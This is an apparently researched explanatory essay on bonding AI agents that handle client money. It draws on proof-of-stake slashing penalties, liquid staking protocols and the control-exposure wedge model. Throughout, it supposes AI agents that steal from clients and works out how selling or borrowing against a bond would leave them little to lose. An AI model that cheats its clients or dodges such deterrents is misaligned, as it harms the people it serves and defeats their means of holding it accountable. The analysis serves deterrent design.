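Most blockchains take only a small part of a validator's stake, even for serious offenses. Alston and colleagues surveyed penalties on large proof-of-stake networks and a few smaller ones. Of the 75 networks with a percentage penalty for signing two conflicting blocks, 63 take between 4% and 6% of the stake. The penalty for being offline is no more than 0.25% on 65 of 79 networks.

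If a client copied the typical 5% penalty, *s* would be 0.05. The minimum bond in the $2,000 example would rise from $4,000 to $80,000, and the agent's $150 margin would cover the cost of locking it up for only 1.7 days. The withdrawal delay alone would usually be longer. Among 54 networks in the survey, about three in five make validators wait at least a week, and the longest delay is 28 days.

Small penalties make more sense for validators than for most AI agents. Two conflicting signatures are enough to prove a validator's offense, so *p* can be close to 1. A single validator can do little damage, and Ethereum increases the penalty when many validators offend at around the same time. Networks often remove offenders too, so they lose future rewards, though an offender can usually return under a new identity. An AI agent that controls a client's money can do serious harm alone, and proving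 that it cheated may be difficult.

The 5% penalty may also be popular partly because networks copied one another. Many of them share software from Cosmos, and Alston and colleagues suggest both copying and similar needs as explanations for the similar penalties. The same percentage can also mean very different sums. For a validator with the minimum stake, the penalty for signing conflicting blocks is about $52 or less on three-fifths of the networks, but reaches $375,600 on one.

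Taking the whole bond for every offense would keep the minimum bond low but punish honest agents heavily for ordinary mistakes. A software fault can make validators sign conflicting blocks, and Alston and colleagues point out that a protocol can't reliably distinguish this from malice. A bond for an AI agent could instead carry different penalties for different offenses, as the networks' bonds do. At the 0.25% rate for being offline, an agent that missed a deadline would lose $10 of a $4,000 bond, while one that provably stole from its client could lose all of it.

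## How liquid staking gives back the use of locked stake

Interest does little for an agent that can earn high returns elsewhere, so such an agent needs its principal back. Liquid staking gives the principal back to people who stake ether. CoinLab's *Liquid staking explained* put the market at $38.9 billion on 27 November 2026. Five weeks earlier, InsideBitcoins' *Liquid staking protocols by Value Locked* had counted $54.6 billion across 108 protocols, 43% of it in Lido. The price of ether fell by about 30% over roughly the same weeks, which is enough to explain the drop without people leaving liquid staking.

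### From deposit to token

A holder can send any amount of ether to the protocol's smart contract, because the protocol pools deposits until it can fund validators. It then divides the pool among operators, the firms or individuals that run the validators. Gogol and colleagues describe this allocation as random, so depositors do not choose their operators. In return for the deposit, the contract issues LSTs of equal value, which the depositor can sell the same day while the ether stays staked.

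The contract cannot see validators' balances directly, so a group of reporting programs called oracles sends it an update, at Lido normally once a day. Lido records each holder's position as a number of shares and works out the stETH balance from them:

balance = holder's shares × total pooled ether / total shares.

If rewards add 0.01% to the pool, every balance grows by 0.01% without any transfer. Many smart contracts cannot handle a balance that changes by itself, so Lido also offers wstETH, a wrapped version whose quantity stays fixed while its value rises. By late November 2026, one wstETH was worth about 1.25 ETH. Lido keeps 10% of the rewards as a fee, and CoinLab puts the yield after the fee at 2.34% a year.

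The same formula spreads slashing losses across holders. A loss reduces the total pooled ether, so every balance shrinks by the same percentage, whichever operator was at fault.

### What the operators have to post

Some protocols make operators post capital of their own, which absorbs losses before the holders do. Dordal i Carreras, Heesen and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Liquid Staking and the Control-Exposure Wedge*, write the loss that reaches the holders as

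max(0, γ − *x*) × *S*,

where *S* is the stake the operator manages, γ is the share of it that the network slashes, and *x* is the operator's capital per unit of stake. Their figures for *x* on 13 December 2025 vary widely:

| Protocol | Capital per ETH managed | For a 32 ETH validator | Form of the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido, curated operators | 0 | 0 | None required |
| Lido, community operators | 0.075 | 2.4 ETH | ETH, stETH or wstETH |
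| ether.fi | 0 | 0 | None required |
| Rocket Pool | 0.325 | 10.4 ETH | 0.25 in ETH, 0.075 in the protocol's token, RPL |
| StakeWise, standard vaults | 0.131 | 4.2 ETH | 0.031 from the operator, 0.10 as a retained slice |
| StakeWise, approved vaults | 0.032 | 1.0 ETH | ETH and the protocol's token, SWISE |

Curated operators at Lido and operators at ether.fi post no collateral because the protocols choose them. Anyone can become a Lido community operator or join Rocket Pool, so the capital those operators post has to partly replace vetting. The protocols that rely on vetting are much larger. Lido managed 24.2% of all staked ether across both of its modules and ether.fi managed 7.6%, compared with 1.7% for Rocket Pool and 1.0% for StakeWise. An AI agent that can easily get a new identity is hard to vet, so a designer should look to the protocols that are open to anyone.

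Whether the capital is enough depends on how many validators are slashed together. *Liquid staking* (Lehar, Parlour and Yuan, 2026) puts the usual slashing penalty at 1 ETH out of 32, rising to 25 ETH if the network slashes a quarter of all validators. A community operator's 2.4 ETH covers the usual penalty, but with a 25 ETH penalty, holders would bear the other 22.6 ETH per validator. Lido's validators hold nearly a quarter of all staked ether, so a fault common to all of them could set off a penalty close to 25 ETH each.

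StakeWise also differs from the others in how it issues its token, osETH. Lido, ether.fi and Rocket Pool issue tokens at par, so someone who deposits 10 ETH gets tokens worth 10 ETH. In a standard StakeWise vault, someone with 10 ETH staked can mint osETH worth at most 9 ETH. The remaining 1 ETH absorbs losses before they reach osETH holders. It belongs to the person who minted the osETH, who isn't necessarily the operator.

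If liquid staking tokens were issued at par, an agent that posted a $4,000 bond could take out the full $4,000. If 10% were held back, the agent could take out $3,600. Keeping the remaining $400 locked for 13 weeks would cost $40 for an agent with a 40% annual cost of capital.

### Posting a token or receiving one

A designer who wants to use LSTs must first decide whether the agent will post an LST as its bond or receive a token in return for posting a bond, because only the second option frees the principal.

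Lido's community operators who post stETH as a bond keep earning staking rewards on it, but they cannot sell or spend the token while the contract holds it. At a yield of 2.34%, a $4,000 bond in stETH earns about $23 over 13 weeks, a small part of the 40% agent's $400 lock-up cost. The agent would still lose the whole bond if it cheated.

The client bears the risk that the bond will shrink because an unrelated operator gets slashed. A client that receives forfeited stETH also has to sell it at the market price or wait to redeem it. To keep $4,000 of protection if stETH trades at a 5% discount to ether, a designer would need to ask for about $4,210 in stETH. Ether posted directly has no such discount, although its dollar price moves just as much.

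Receiving a token has a much larger effect on the lock-up cost. From May 2023 to April 2026, stETH's daily closing price averaged 0.12% below ether's, according to Lehar and colleagues. An agent that received a similar token for its $4,000 bond could sell it for about $3,995 and reuse nearly all of its capital. The sale would also transfer the risk of forfeiture to the buyer, which weakens the deterrent.

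The two arrangements are easy to confuse because a contract can combine them. It might accept stETH as a bond and then issue the agent a receipt for it. If the agent can transfer the receipt, it can sell its claim on the bond, whatever asset the contract accepted. A designer should check whether agents can transfer any of the tokens the contract issues, including records of pending withdrawals.

### Who uses the freed capital

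Most LST holders seem to make little use of the tokens' liquidity. Kraner, Pennella and colleagues (2025), in *Money in Motion*, traced transfers of stETH and wstETH from December 2020 to November 2024 and calculated how quickly each address passed its tokens on. Both tokens changed hands much faster than the cryptocurrencies in earlier studies. However, about 99% of the stETH turnover came from the 1,011 addresses, out of about 490,000, that had each received at least 10,000 stETH. The other holders mostly kept their tokens and collected the rewards.

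The true concentration is probably lower, because one address can be a smart contract that pools the money of thousands of people. The measure also counts a token that moves on after 10 blocks a thousand times as much as one that moves on after 10,000, so a few busy trading contracts can dominate the total.

Outside the centralized exchanges, most wstETH sat in five contracts. Four belonged to the lending services Aave, Spark and Sky, and one to the trading service Balancer. Active users therefore seem to borrow against their tokens at least as often as they sell them. AI agents that post bonds would probably resemble this active minority, since an agent with no better use for its money has little to gain from a tradable claim on it.

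### What it costs to leave in a hurry

A holder who wants ether can sell the token or redeem it with the protocol. In the process that Lido's *Withdrawals* describes, the holder locks up stETH and receives unstETH, a token that records a place in the queue. Lido serves requests in order and in daily batches, first from a buffer of unstaked ether and then by withdrawing validators, which have to pass through Ethereum's own exit queue. Lido says a redemption normally takes one to five days, and its *Withdrawal Queue ERC721* explains that the holder earns no rewards in the meantime.

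Lehar and colleagues found that Lido's buffer for redemptions held a median of 4,155 ETH, or 0.05% of the pool, while holders asked to redeem a median of 9,248 ETH a day. Requests exceeded the buffer on 76% of days, so Lido depends on new deposits, rewards and validator exits to pay holders.

A sale is immediate, but the seller has to accept the market price. An agent that earns *r* a year and would have to wait *T* years for redemption does better by selling if the discount is below

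*rT*/(1 + *rT*).

With a two-week wait, an agent that earns 40% a year on its money should sell at any discount up to about 1.5%, while one that earns 5% should sell only if the discount is below about 0.2%. Agents with the best uses for their money will therefore tend to sell first.

Redemption also limits how large the discount can get. If stETH trades at a discount, a trader can buy it, redeem it at full value and keep the difference, and these purchases push the price back up. Traders could not do this in 2022 because Ethereum did not yet allow unstaking. Gogol, Kraner and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical and Theoretical Analysis of Liquid Staking Protocols*, found that stETH and Rocket Pool's rETH both did worse than ordinary staking between the collapse of the Terra blockchain in May 2022 and that of the exchange FTX in November. The market price of rETH stayed below the value of the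 ether behind it during that time. Kraner and colleagues note that the fall in stETH that year caused serious trouble for holders who had borrowed heavily.

Redemptions have made later discounts smaller, but they narrow a discount slowly when the exit queue is long. Blockworks' *Ethereum stakers face 9-day wait as stETH loops fall into the red* put the price of stETH at about 0.995 ETH during a rush to unstake in July 2025. A trader who bought at that price and redeemed nine days later would have earned an annualized return of about 20%, yet the discount persisted. The money available for trading stETH on the blockchain had also dropped, from $280 million to $180 million. Redemptions at Lido took up to 12 to 13 days that August and September.

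The queue can also grow very quickly for reasons unrelated to the person waiting in it. Thompson (2026), in *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity*, reported that the queue grew from about 166,000 ETH on 29 September 2026 to 851,000 ETH on 2 October. MetaMask, which makes a popular cryptocurrency wallet, had begun withdrawing its validators after a security incident. By 5 October, the queue still held about 786,000 ETH, worth just over $2 billion, and the wait was close to 14 days. Haberler (2026), in *Ethereum'da çıkış kuyruğu uzadı*, also reported a wait of about two weeks and expected the ether to return to staking afterwards.

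At the pace those figures imply, the wait before the rush was about three days. For a 40% agent with $4,000 of staked ether, the cost of waiting in the exit queue would have risen from about $13 to $61. A designer who accepts staked tokens should therefore treat the length of the lock as a range rather than a fixed number.

### Runs

A discount on the token can also lead to a larger one. Lehar and colleagues model a staking pool much as economists model a bank. Some depositors leave because they have found a better use for their money. The others each decide whether to stay based on an imperfect signal of how sound the pool is. Without a market for the token, everyone who leaves has to redeem, and the pool fails if the requests exceed its reserve plus whatever it can borrow.

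When depositors can sell their claims on a market, the most worried sell at once, and the rest look at the price before deciding whether to redeem. Sales help the pool because buyers take over the claims, so the pool does not have to pay anyone. But if the price falls, the remaining depositors may conclude that something is wrong.

With settings based partly on Lido, including a 5% cost for leaving early under stress, the chance of a run is 47.1% without a market and 19.3% with one. The chance falls to 10.5% if the market is very deep, but rises to about 50% if it is very thin, which is slightly worse than having no market.

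The average token price in the model is about 0.65 ETH, compared with about 0.99 in the data. The modeled pool is therefore in far more trouble than the real one, so these probabilities are not forecasts for Lido. The data support one part of the mechanism. When the discount on stETH was one percentage point deeper, holders redeemed an extra 0.05% to 0.06% of all stETH the next day, about a third of average daily redemptions. Redemptions did not predict later discounts.

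*Does Lock-up Lead to Stability* (2024), a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, finds that longer lock-ups reduce the risk of a run but do not eliminate it.

The result for thin markets is the most relevant to AI agents. A token issued against a single agent's bond would have very few buyers, because each buyer would have to investigate that agent. It would probably sell at a much larger discount than stETH, and the discount could widen sharply at the first rumor of a dispute. Pooling many agents' bonds would make the token easier to trade, but all token holders would share the loss when one agent cheats.

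### Leaving before anyone finds the misconduct

Waiting periods keep stake open to slashing until evidence of misconduct can emerge. Someone who stakes directly and gets slashed must wait 36 days to recover what is left. Lido says its users can avoid this delay because it can pay them from its buffer or from another validator. Selling the token is even faster, and it passes any later slashing loss to the buyer.

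Lido has closed part of this gap for people who redeem. Their requests remain exposed to slashing while they wait, so the payout can fall but cannot rise. If penalties become severe, Lido switches to an emergency "bunker mode", in which, according to Lido's *Accounting Oracle*, requests have to wait until the protocol has spread the relevant losses across all holders. Holders can still sell stETH on the market. They can also join the redemption queue and then sell their place in it, because unstETH is transferable.

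Some ordinary stakers consider this unfair. *Staking is priced incorrectly*, a post on the Celestia blockchain's forum by someone who had worked with liquid staking teams for several years, complains that liquid stakers can leave when something goes wrong while other stakers cannot. The others therefore bear more risk and have more reason to care how the network is run, yet they earn no more for it. The post estimates that 60% to 80% of staking rewards pay stakers for being unable to leave, and suggests that liquid stakers should not receive that part.

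That estimate is a personal judgment, but current yields support the complaint. In late November 2026, stETH paid 2.34% a year after fees, while validators across the network earned 2.43%. Holders of stETH gave up less than a tenth of a percentage point in exchange for being able to exit at any time. Following the post's suggestion, a bond contract could pay full interest only to agents that don't take a transferable token.

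The complaint does not account for buyers, who pay less for the token once a problem becomes public. A holder who sells at that point still bears much of the loss, and can avoid it only by selling before buyers learn of the problem. Most stETH holders do not run validators and have no early warning, but an agent that sells a claim on its own bond knows before any buyer does whether it is about to cheat.

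## What the agent can still lose after selling its claim

An operator that sells its claim on a stake still runs the validator, so it can decide whether to attack after it has been paid. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues model this sequence and call the problem a control-exposure wedge, because the operator controls the whole stake but would lose only the part it has not sold.

The model has two dates. On the first, a strategic operator puts enough ether into a liquid staking protocol to carry out an attack. It must leave a share of the ether locked as a bond, and for the rest it receives tokens that it can sell. On the second date, it chooses whether to attack. The other operators in the pool never attack, whatever the incentives.

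If the attack happens, the network slashes part of the attacking stake. The operator's bond absorbs this loss before the token holders do. Ether also loses value, because people lose confidence in the blockchain.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the paper's example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Stake needed for an attack, all of it run by the attacker | 2/3 |
| *a* | The attacker's private gain from the attack | 0.25 |
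| *g* | Share of the attacking stake that the network slashes | 0.45 |
| *d* | Fall in the value of ether after an attack | 0.4 |
| *x* | Bond ratio: the bond divided by the stake the operator controls | Varies |
| *l* | Staking reward per unit of stake | 0.095 |
| *t* | Share of the reward that the protocol keeps as its fee | 0.5 |

Amounts are in units of ether, and the whole pool holds one unit. The slashing share *g* is the γ in the earlier formula for losses that reach token holders. Here *a* is the attacker's gain, although it stood for the lock-up cost in the model by Gatta and colleagues.

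### The largest gain that a stake can deter

Under ordinary staking, the operator cannot sell anything before it attacks. Slashing leaves it with (1 − *g*)*S*, and the fall in ether reduces the value of that to (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*)*S*. An honest operator keeps *S* and earns a reward of *lS*. Attacking therefore does not pay as long as

*a* ≤ *S*(*l* + *d* + (1 − *d*)*g*).

With the paper's numbers, the limit is 0.51. Slashing accounts for 0.30 of this, the fall in value of the remaining stake for about 0.15, and the lost reward for 0.06. The attacker's gain of 0.25 is less than half the limit, so an attack is not worthwhile.

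Now suppose the operator can sell its tokens at full price. It receives (1 − *x*)*S* before it makes its decision, and only the bond, *xS*, is still at risk. If the bond is smaller than the slashing penalty, the operator loses all of it. If it is larger, the operator keeps what is left after slashing, which then falls in value with the rest of the ether. An honest operator earns (1 − *t*)*lS* after the protocol's fee. The limit becomes

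*a* ≤ *S*((1 − *t*)*l* + *dx* + (1 − *d*)min(*g*, *x*)).

For any bond ratio below *g*, this simplifies to *S*((1 − *t*)*l* + *x*). The operator risks only its bond and its reward. The fall in ether's price no longer appears in the formula because the operator has no stake left to lose value. This assumes that it has also moved the proceeds of the sale out of ether.

Without a bond, the largest gain that staking deters drops from 0.51 to 0.03. At a bond ratio of 0.075, which Lido requires of its community operators, the largest deterred gain is 0.08. Deterring a gain of 0.25 requires a bond ratio of about 0.33.

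Increasing the bond above *g* adds less deterrence, because slashing does not take the extra money. The attacker loses only 0.4 units for each extra unit of bond, from the fall in its value. Even if the operator had to keep its whole stake locked, the limit would be 0.48 rather than 0.51, because the protocol's fee reduces the reward for honesty.

### How likely an attack becomes

The calculation so far assumes that buyers pay full price for the tokens. If they expect an attack, they will pay less, which makes selling and attacking less attractive. The price and the probability of an attack therefore have to be consistent with each other.

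At a bond ratio of 0.2, the operator can sell 0.533 tokens. If buyers were sure that no attack was coming, they would pay the full price of 1. The operator would then earn 0.117 by selling and attacking but only 0.032 by staying honest, so it would attack and the buyers would be wrong. If buyers were sure of an attack, they would pay 0.79, the ether that would remain behind each token. Attacking would then earn the operator only 0.006, so it would stay honest and the buyers would again be wrong.

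The only consistent price is about 0.84, at which attacking and staying honest both earn 0.032. Buyers will pay exactly that if they put the probability of an attack at 0.77. The same reasoning gives the results for other bonds:

| Bond ratio | Largest gain deterred if tokens sell at full price | Token price | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 1 |
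| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 0.35 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0 |

An attack is certain at bond ratios below about 0.08 and possible up to about 0.33.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not an estimate of the risk to Ethereum. The 9.5% reward and 50% fee are far above Lido's 2.43% and 10% in November 2026. A gain of 0.25 is 37.5% of the attacking stake. With about 35.7 million ether staked, as in December 2025, an attacker with two-thirds of it would have to gain nearly 9 million ether, worth well over $10 billion. No liquid staking protocol manages two-thirds of the stake, let alone a single operator within one.

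The result also depends on how much future income the operator would give up. In an appendix, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues repeat the game until the first attack, so an attacker also loses all its later rewards. Per unit of stake, these are worth (1 − *t*)*l*/(1 − β), where β is the weight the operator puts on the next period. If β is 0.9, the rewards in the example are worth 0.475, more than the gain of 0.375, so no bond is needed. With Lido's actual reward and fee and a period of one year, future rewards are worth only about 0.22, and the operator needs a bond ratio of about 0.16. An operator with more future income to lose needs a smaller bond, as in the model by Gatta and colleagues.

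In another appendix, the attacker can stake directly instead of joining the pool, which removes some of the outcomes in which an attack is possible. At a bond ratio of 0.2, for example, an operator that expects to earn 0.032 in the pool could earn 0.063 by staking directly, without the fee. But if it stayed out of the pool and buyers began to pay full price again, it could earn 0.117 by joining and attacking. The option to stake directly therefore makes the figure of 0.77 less reliable but does not make the bond sufficient.

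Dordal i Carreras and colleagues also analyze Lido and similar protocols, where depositors supply the ether and the operator posts only the bond. With a bond ratio of 0.075, an operator controls about 13 ether for each one it posts, without having to sell anything. They find that liquid staking again weakens deterrence whenever the bond is no larger than the slashing penalty. With larger bonds, liquid staking can strengthen deterrence, because the rule they assume for cancelling an attacker's tokens takes more from the attacker than slashing does.

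### What a lower token price can and cannot prevent

The model only partly supports the main objection to worrying about sold claims. The objection is that buyers will protect themselves by refusing to pay full price for a token issued by an operator who seems likely to attack, so such an operator would gain little by selling.

Buyers account for losses inside the pool. At a bond ratio of 0.2, slashing destroys 0.30 units of ether, and the bond covers 0.13. The remaining 0.17 is spread across 0.8 units of tokens, a loss of about 0.21 per token. Buyers reduce what they will pay in proportion to the probability of an attack.

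To measure how much this helps, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues compare it with a market in which the token price is fixed at 1. In that market, the operator always attacks if the bond ratio is below 0.33. When the price can move, an attack is no longer certain at ratios between 0.08 and 0.33. But ruling one out still requires a ratio of 0.33, because buyers who are confident that no attack is coming will pay full price, and at full price only the bond and the lost reward deter the operator.

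Losses outside the pool do not affect the token's price, because the token trades against ether. A token backed by 0.79 ether is worth 0.79 ether whether ether trades at $2,500 or $1,500. The 40% fall in ether hurts everyone who holds it, including people who have never used liquid staking, but it does not reduce what the attacker receives for its tokens. Under ordinary staking, the attacker would have borne its share of that fall.

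If an attack did not reduce the value of ether, passing slashing losses to token holders would not make the outcome in the model any less efficient, because buyers would already have paid a lower price to compensate for those losses. The harm comes from the extra attacks and the losses they impose on people who took no part in the sale.

The price is also a poor deterrent when the dishonest operator runs only a small part of the pool. In the example it runs two-thirds of the pool, so its misconduct has a large effect on every token. Suppose instead that it ran 1% of the pool and had some other profitable way to break the rules, with the same gain and penalty per unit of stake. At a bond ratio of 0.2, the ether behind each token would fall by only 0.3% even if the operator were certain to cheat. Buyers would barely lower their price, and the operator would cheat at almost any bond ratio below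 0.33.

In the model, an honest operator earns the same amount whatever the token price, which makes sense if it holds its tokens until it can redeem them at full value. The price therefore affects whether the operator sells and attacks or holds and stays honest. Once it has sold, it keeps the money whether or not it attacks, so the sale price no longer affects its decision.

At a bond ratio of 0.2, an operator that has already sold its tokens gains 0.25 by attacking and loses 0.165 in bond and rewards, so it will attack even if buyers paid only 0.84. So will an operator that sold because it needed cash and discovered a chance to attack a month later. Cautious buyers can discourage an operator from selling, but they cannot deter it from attacking after it has sold.

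### Do buyers notice the risk?

In practice, the price of stETH includes almost no discount for the risk of an attack. Hasbrouck, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Market Inefficiency in Cryptoasset Markets*, report that the daily average price never fell below 0.990 ether between January 2023 and September 2025. Buyers may be right to see little danger, since most of Lido's stake is with operators that it has vetted. But Lehar and colleagues point out that the network never slashed many validators together during the period they studied, so nobody knows how the price would respond to that risk. The risk is also hard for buyers to assess in advance, because they cannot see where a protocol's operators keep their servers. About 22% of all Ethereum nodes run on Amazon's cloud service, where one fault could affect many of them.

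The deepest discount on record followed the collapse of the Terra blockchain and had little to do with slashing. Xiong and colleagues found that stETH fell to 0.931 ether on 18 May 2022. Investors had moved about 614,000 units of a wrapped form of stETH from Terra back to Ethereum and turned 98% of them into ordinary stETH, and heavy selling pushed the price down. The 6.9% discount was less than half of what the model produces at a bond ratio of 0.2.

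Some evidence suggests that token prices respond to how well a pool is run. Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026), in *Your Loss is My Gain*, compared the returns that six Ethereum pools earned from staking with changes in their tokens' prices over the following 180 days. The two were positively correlated in every pool, from 0.11 for Mantle to 0.65 for Coinbase, with Lido at 0.39. However, many of these tokens accumulate staking rewards in their price, so a better-performing pool's token tends to gain more even if buyers ignore how the pool is run. Also, an operator's plan to attack would not be public the way staking returns are.

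Investors who choose between staking pools seem to pay much more attention to fees than to returns. Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2026), in *Competition in Crypto Staking*, find that a pool's assets fall by about 1.7% when its fee rises by one percentage point, but grow by only 0.03% when its expected annual return rises by the same amount. People who overlook a difference in returns seem unlikely to notice a small change in the probability of slashing.

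Hasbrouck and colleagues also tested whether investors move their money to wherever ether earns the most. They compared staking ether, lending it, and lending stETH. If money moved freely, the interest on stETH loans would change one for one with the gaps between the other yields. The measured responses were −0.23 and 0.02 instead of 1. The method allows for any price investors might put on the risk of a discount. The result suggests that something keeps money from moving to correct prices, even in the largest of these markets, but this is not a direct test of how buyers price slashing.

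Real buyers respond to some public information, but there is little evidence that they could detect an operator planning to cheat. A bond designer should therefore treat the model's well-informed buyers as a best case.

### When honest operators can join or leave

So far, the amount of honest stake has been fixed, and a protocol could prevent attacks by raising the bond ratio to 0.33. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues then let honest operators decide whether to join. Buyers and operators both require a return of μ, which they could earn elsewhere. Ethereum pays a lower reward rate as total stake grows, so operators keep joining until the reward rate after the protocol's fee falls to μ.

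If nobody expects an attack, the amount of honest stake does not depend on the size of the bond. A larger bond ties up more of the operators' money and less of the token buyers', but both groups require the same return, so the total cost of capital stays the same.

That would not hold for AI agents with better uses for their money. Suppose token buyers require 4% a year but the operator can earn 40% elsewhere. If the paper's entry condition is modified to give the operator a separate return, the reward must be about 12% at a bond ratio of 0.2 and about 19% at 0.4. Raising the bond would drive such agents away even if nobody expected an attack.

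Honest stake is lower when an attack is possible, because operators expect to lose money if it happens. The protocol earns fees on the stake it manages, and in the model its revenue is highest when there is no risk of attack. It therefore has a financial incentive to keep that risk low, even without counting the losses of other ether holders.

However, those who want to prevent attacks may not be able to. A larger bond can increase or decrease honest stake overall. It protects token holders from slashing, which encourages participation, but it also leaves honest operators with more money exposed to a fall in ether, which discourages them. Because token holders then have less to lose, the token price also falls less when they suspect an attack, so the threat of a price fall is a weaker deterrent.

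The same bond can also lead to more than one outcome. An attacker needs a fixed share of the total stake, so attacks require more stake when many honest operators take part. In their presentation of the paper, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues say that more honest stake makes an attack less profitable per unit of stake, and the lower risk attracts more honest stake. Conversely, if operators expect an attack, fewer join, so an attack requires less stake and becomes more likely.

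For bonds no larger than the slashing penalty, the smallest bond ratio at which an outcome without attacks can last is

1 − (1 + μ)² + (1 + μ)*a*/*S*.

With a required return of 4% and a gain of 0.25, this is 0.31 if an attack takes two-thirds of a unit of stake. If honest stake falls and an attack takes only half a unit, it rises to 0.44. A bond set when the market has many operators can therefore be too low after some of them leave.

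Even a bond that covers the whole slashing penalty may not rule out the bad outcome. Such a bond protects token holders from slashing, and the token price stops responding to the risk, but an attack can still be profitable if participation is low. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues conclude that a protocol may need other safeguards too. The most direct one in their model is to restrict who can become an operator.

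Carré and Gabriel (2024) reach a compatible result in *Liquid Staking: When Does It Help?*, using a different model, in which stakers put their freed capital into a lending pool. In their model, liquid staking is an improvement when there are no frictions, but it can make a blockchain less secure when security depends on how much people choose to stake. It can also make stake more concentrated when some investors are large.

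Most jobs for AI agents do not have this feedback, because stealing from one client is no easier when honest agents leave the market. It could matter for panels that check agents' work, if members vote in proportion to their stake. When honest members leave such a panel, a dishonest member needs less stake to control the result.

### How an AI agent's bond differs

A theft by one AI agent would not reduce the value of the dollar or of ether, so *d* is zero for most agent bonds. In the paper's example, setting *d* to zero would lower the largest gain deterred by ordinary staking from 0.51 to 0.36. The bond ratio needed after a sale would still be 0.33, because a seller has no stake left that could lose value. But any part of a bond that the contract cannot take would no longer deter theft.

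The price of a claim on the agent's bond leaves out the client's loss, because a buyer cares whether the agent will forfeit the bond but has no other reason to care how much damage the client suffers.

An agent's bond has an advantage in enforcement over a validator's stake. Dordal i Carreras and colleagues assume that the network slashes an attacker, but *Too Late to Slash* (Chung and Liu-Zhang, 2026) shows how a large enough group of validators could avoid this. The validators first register their interest in an attack through a smart contract. Registering breaks no rule, and if too few register, nothing happens. If enough do, they sign conflicting blocks, keep the evidence out of the blockchain, and withdraw their stake. Joining is therefore worthwhile for any positive gain, however large the stake.

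Chung and Liu-Zhang describe this attack as idealized, and they do not count the fall in the currency's value as a deterrent. If that fall were the attacker's only loss apart from its reward, the bond ratio needed in the example would rise from 0.33 to 0.82. An ordinary AI agent cannot block a forfeiture in this way, because it does not control the blockchain that holds its bond. The threat of forfeiture is credible as long as whoever judges the agent's work is independent of the agent.

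Suspicion lowers the price of a claim on one agent's bond more than it lowers the price of a pooled token. With the paper's numbers and a bond ratio of 0.2, cheating breaks even at a price of 0.84 for either token. But if buyers were certain of misconduct, a token representing only that operator's stake would be worth 0.69, compared with 0.79 for a pooled token. Its price therefore reaches 0.84 at a lower level of suspicion, and the probability of cheating is 0.51 instead of 0.77. With no bond, the probability is 0.73 instead of 1. The bond needed to rule out cheating is the same for both tokens. Buyers of a single-agent claim also have to investigate the agent themselves, and few may find it worth the trouble.

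The same logic applies to the earlier example, in which a $4,000 bond was just large enough to deter a $2,000 theft that watchers would catch half the time. Now let the agent sell the entire claim to buyers who understand its incentives, and leave aside the delay before the refund. The probability of theft is then

*G*/(*pB*),

or 1 if that is smaller, where *G* is the gain from stealing, *p* the chance of detection and *B* the bond. With a $4,000 bond, theft is certain. An $8,000 bond reduces the probability to 50%, and a $20,000 bond to 20%. No bond of any size brings it to zero, although an agent that had to keep its claim would be deterred by little more than $4,000.

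Even these figures assume that the agent compares selling and stealing with holding and staying honest. An agent that can earn high returns on its money has another reason to sell. If it earns 40% a year and the bond is locked for 13 weeks, it gains by selling its claim for anything above $3,636, a discount of about 9%. Buyers who believe that one agent in ten will steal expect to lose 5% on average, so they would pay up to about $3,800. At that price, even an honest agent with these returns would gain by selling.

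After the sale, however, those agents have nothing left to lose from the bond, and any that care only about money will steal if they get the chance. Buyers who realize this will offer only about $2,000. At that price, agents that plan to stay honest will keep their claims and pay the full lock-up cost. Well-informed buyers therefore preserve the deterrent mainly by refusing to buy, unless they have another reason to trust the agent, such as a valuable reputation or an owner they can sue.

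A designer who allows sales should apply the minimum of *G*/(*ps*) to the exposure the agent retains instead of the amount posted. Here *s* is the share of the bond that a caught agent forfeits. In this example, an $8,000 bond from which the agent can sell $4,000 deters theft as well as a $4,000 bond that it cannot sell, provided that the agent would forfeit all of the half it keeps. The agent's lock-up cost is about the same in both cases. The extra $4,000 comes from buyers and can help compensate the client, but it gives the agent no further reason to behave well.

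## Borrowing against the stake and betting on its loss

An agent can keep its claim on a bond but pass most of the loss to a lender by borrowing against the claim. Suppose it has staked 100 and takes out a non-recourse loan of 75, so the lender can seize the stake but nothing else the agent owns. If the network slashes 20, the agent repays 75 to recover the remaining 80 and is 20 poorer. If the network slashes 50, the agent would have to repay 75 to recover 50, so it keeps the cash and abandons the stake. It then loses 25, the same amount it would lose if the network slashed the entire stake.

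| Amount slashed | Agent's loss, non-recourse loan | Lender's loss | Agent's loss if the lender can reach all its assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Leaving out interest, the agent loses

min(*F*, *B* − *L* + *R*),

where *F* is the amount forfeited, *B* the bond, *L* the loan and *R* whatever other assets the lender can reach. A loan with recourse leaves the loss with the borrower only if *R* is large enough. An agent with no legal name can move the borrowed cash to a new wallet, and *R* is then zero whatever the loan agreement says. A developer who signs for the loan and has a bank account is a different matter.

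The cap also means that the agent loses the same amount for any penalty at or above the cap. If the penalty is 25 for carelessness and 100 for theft, an agent with this loan loses 25 either way, so the larger penalty gives it no extra reason to avoid theft.

In the earlier example, a $4,000 bond was just enough to deter a $2,000 theft that watchers would catch half the time. If the agent borrows $3,000 against the bond without recourse, its expected loss from stealing drops from $2,000 to $500. To restore the deterrent, the client would have to demand a $16,000 bond, since the agent could borrow $12,000 against it at the same loan ratio. As with a partly sold bond, the agent would still have $4,000 of its own money tied up. With a 3% yield on the bond and 5% interest on the loan, 13 weeks would cost the 40% agent about $430, compared with $370 for a plain $4,000 bond with the same yield.

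A lender who understands the agent's incentives would limit the loan to *B* − *G*/*p*, the part of the bond above the minimum that deters theft. Within that limit the agent has no reason to steal, so the loan is safe. In this example the limit is zero for a $4,000 bond and $2,000 for a $6,000 bond. A lender who knows the borrower might therefore protect the client too, but large lending services on blockchains apply the same loan limit to everyone who pledges a given token.

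### Borrowing and staking again

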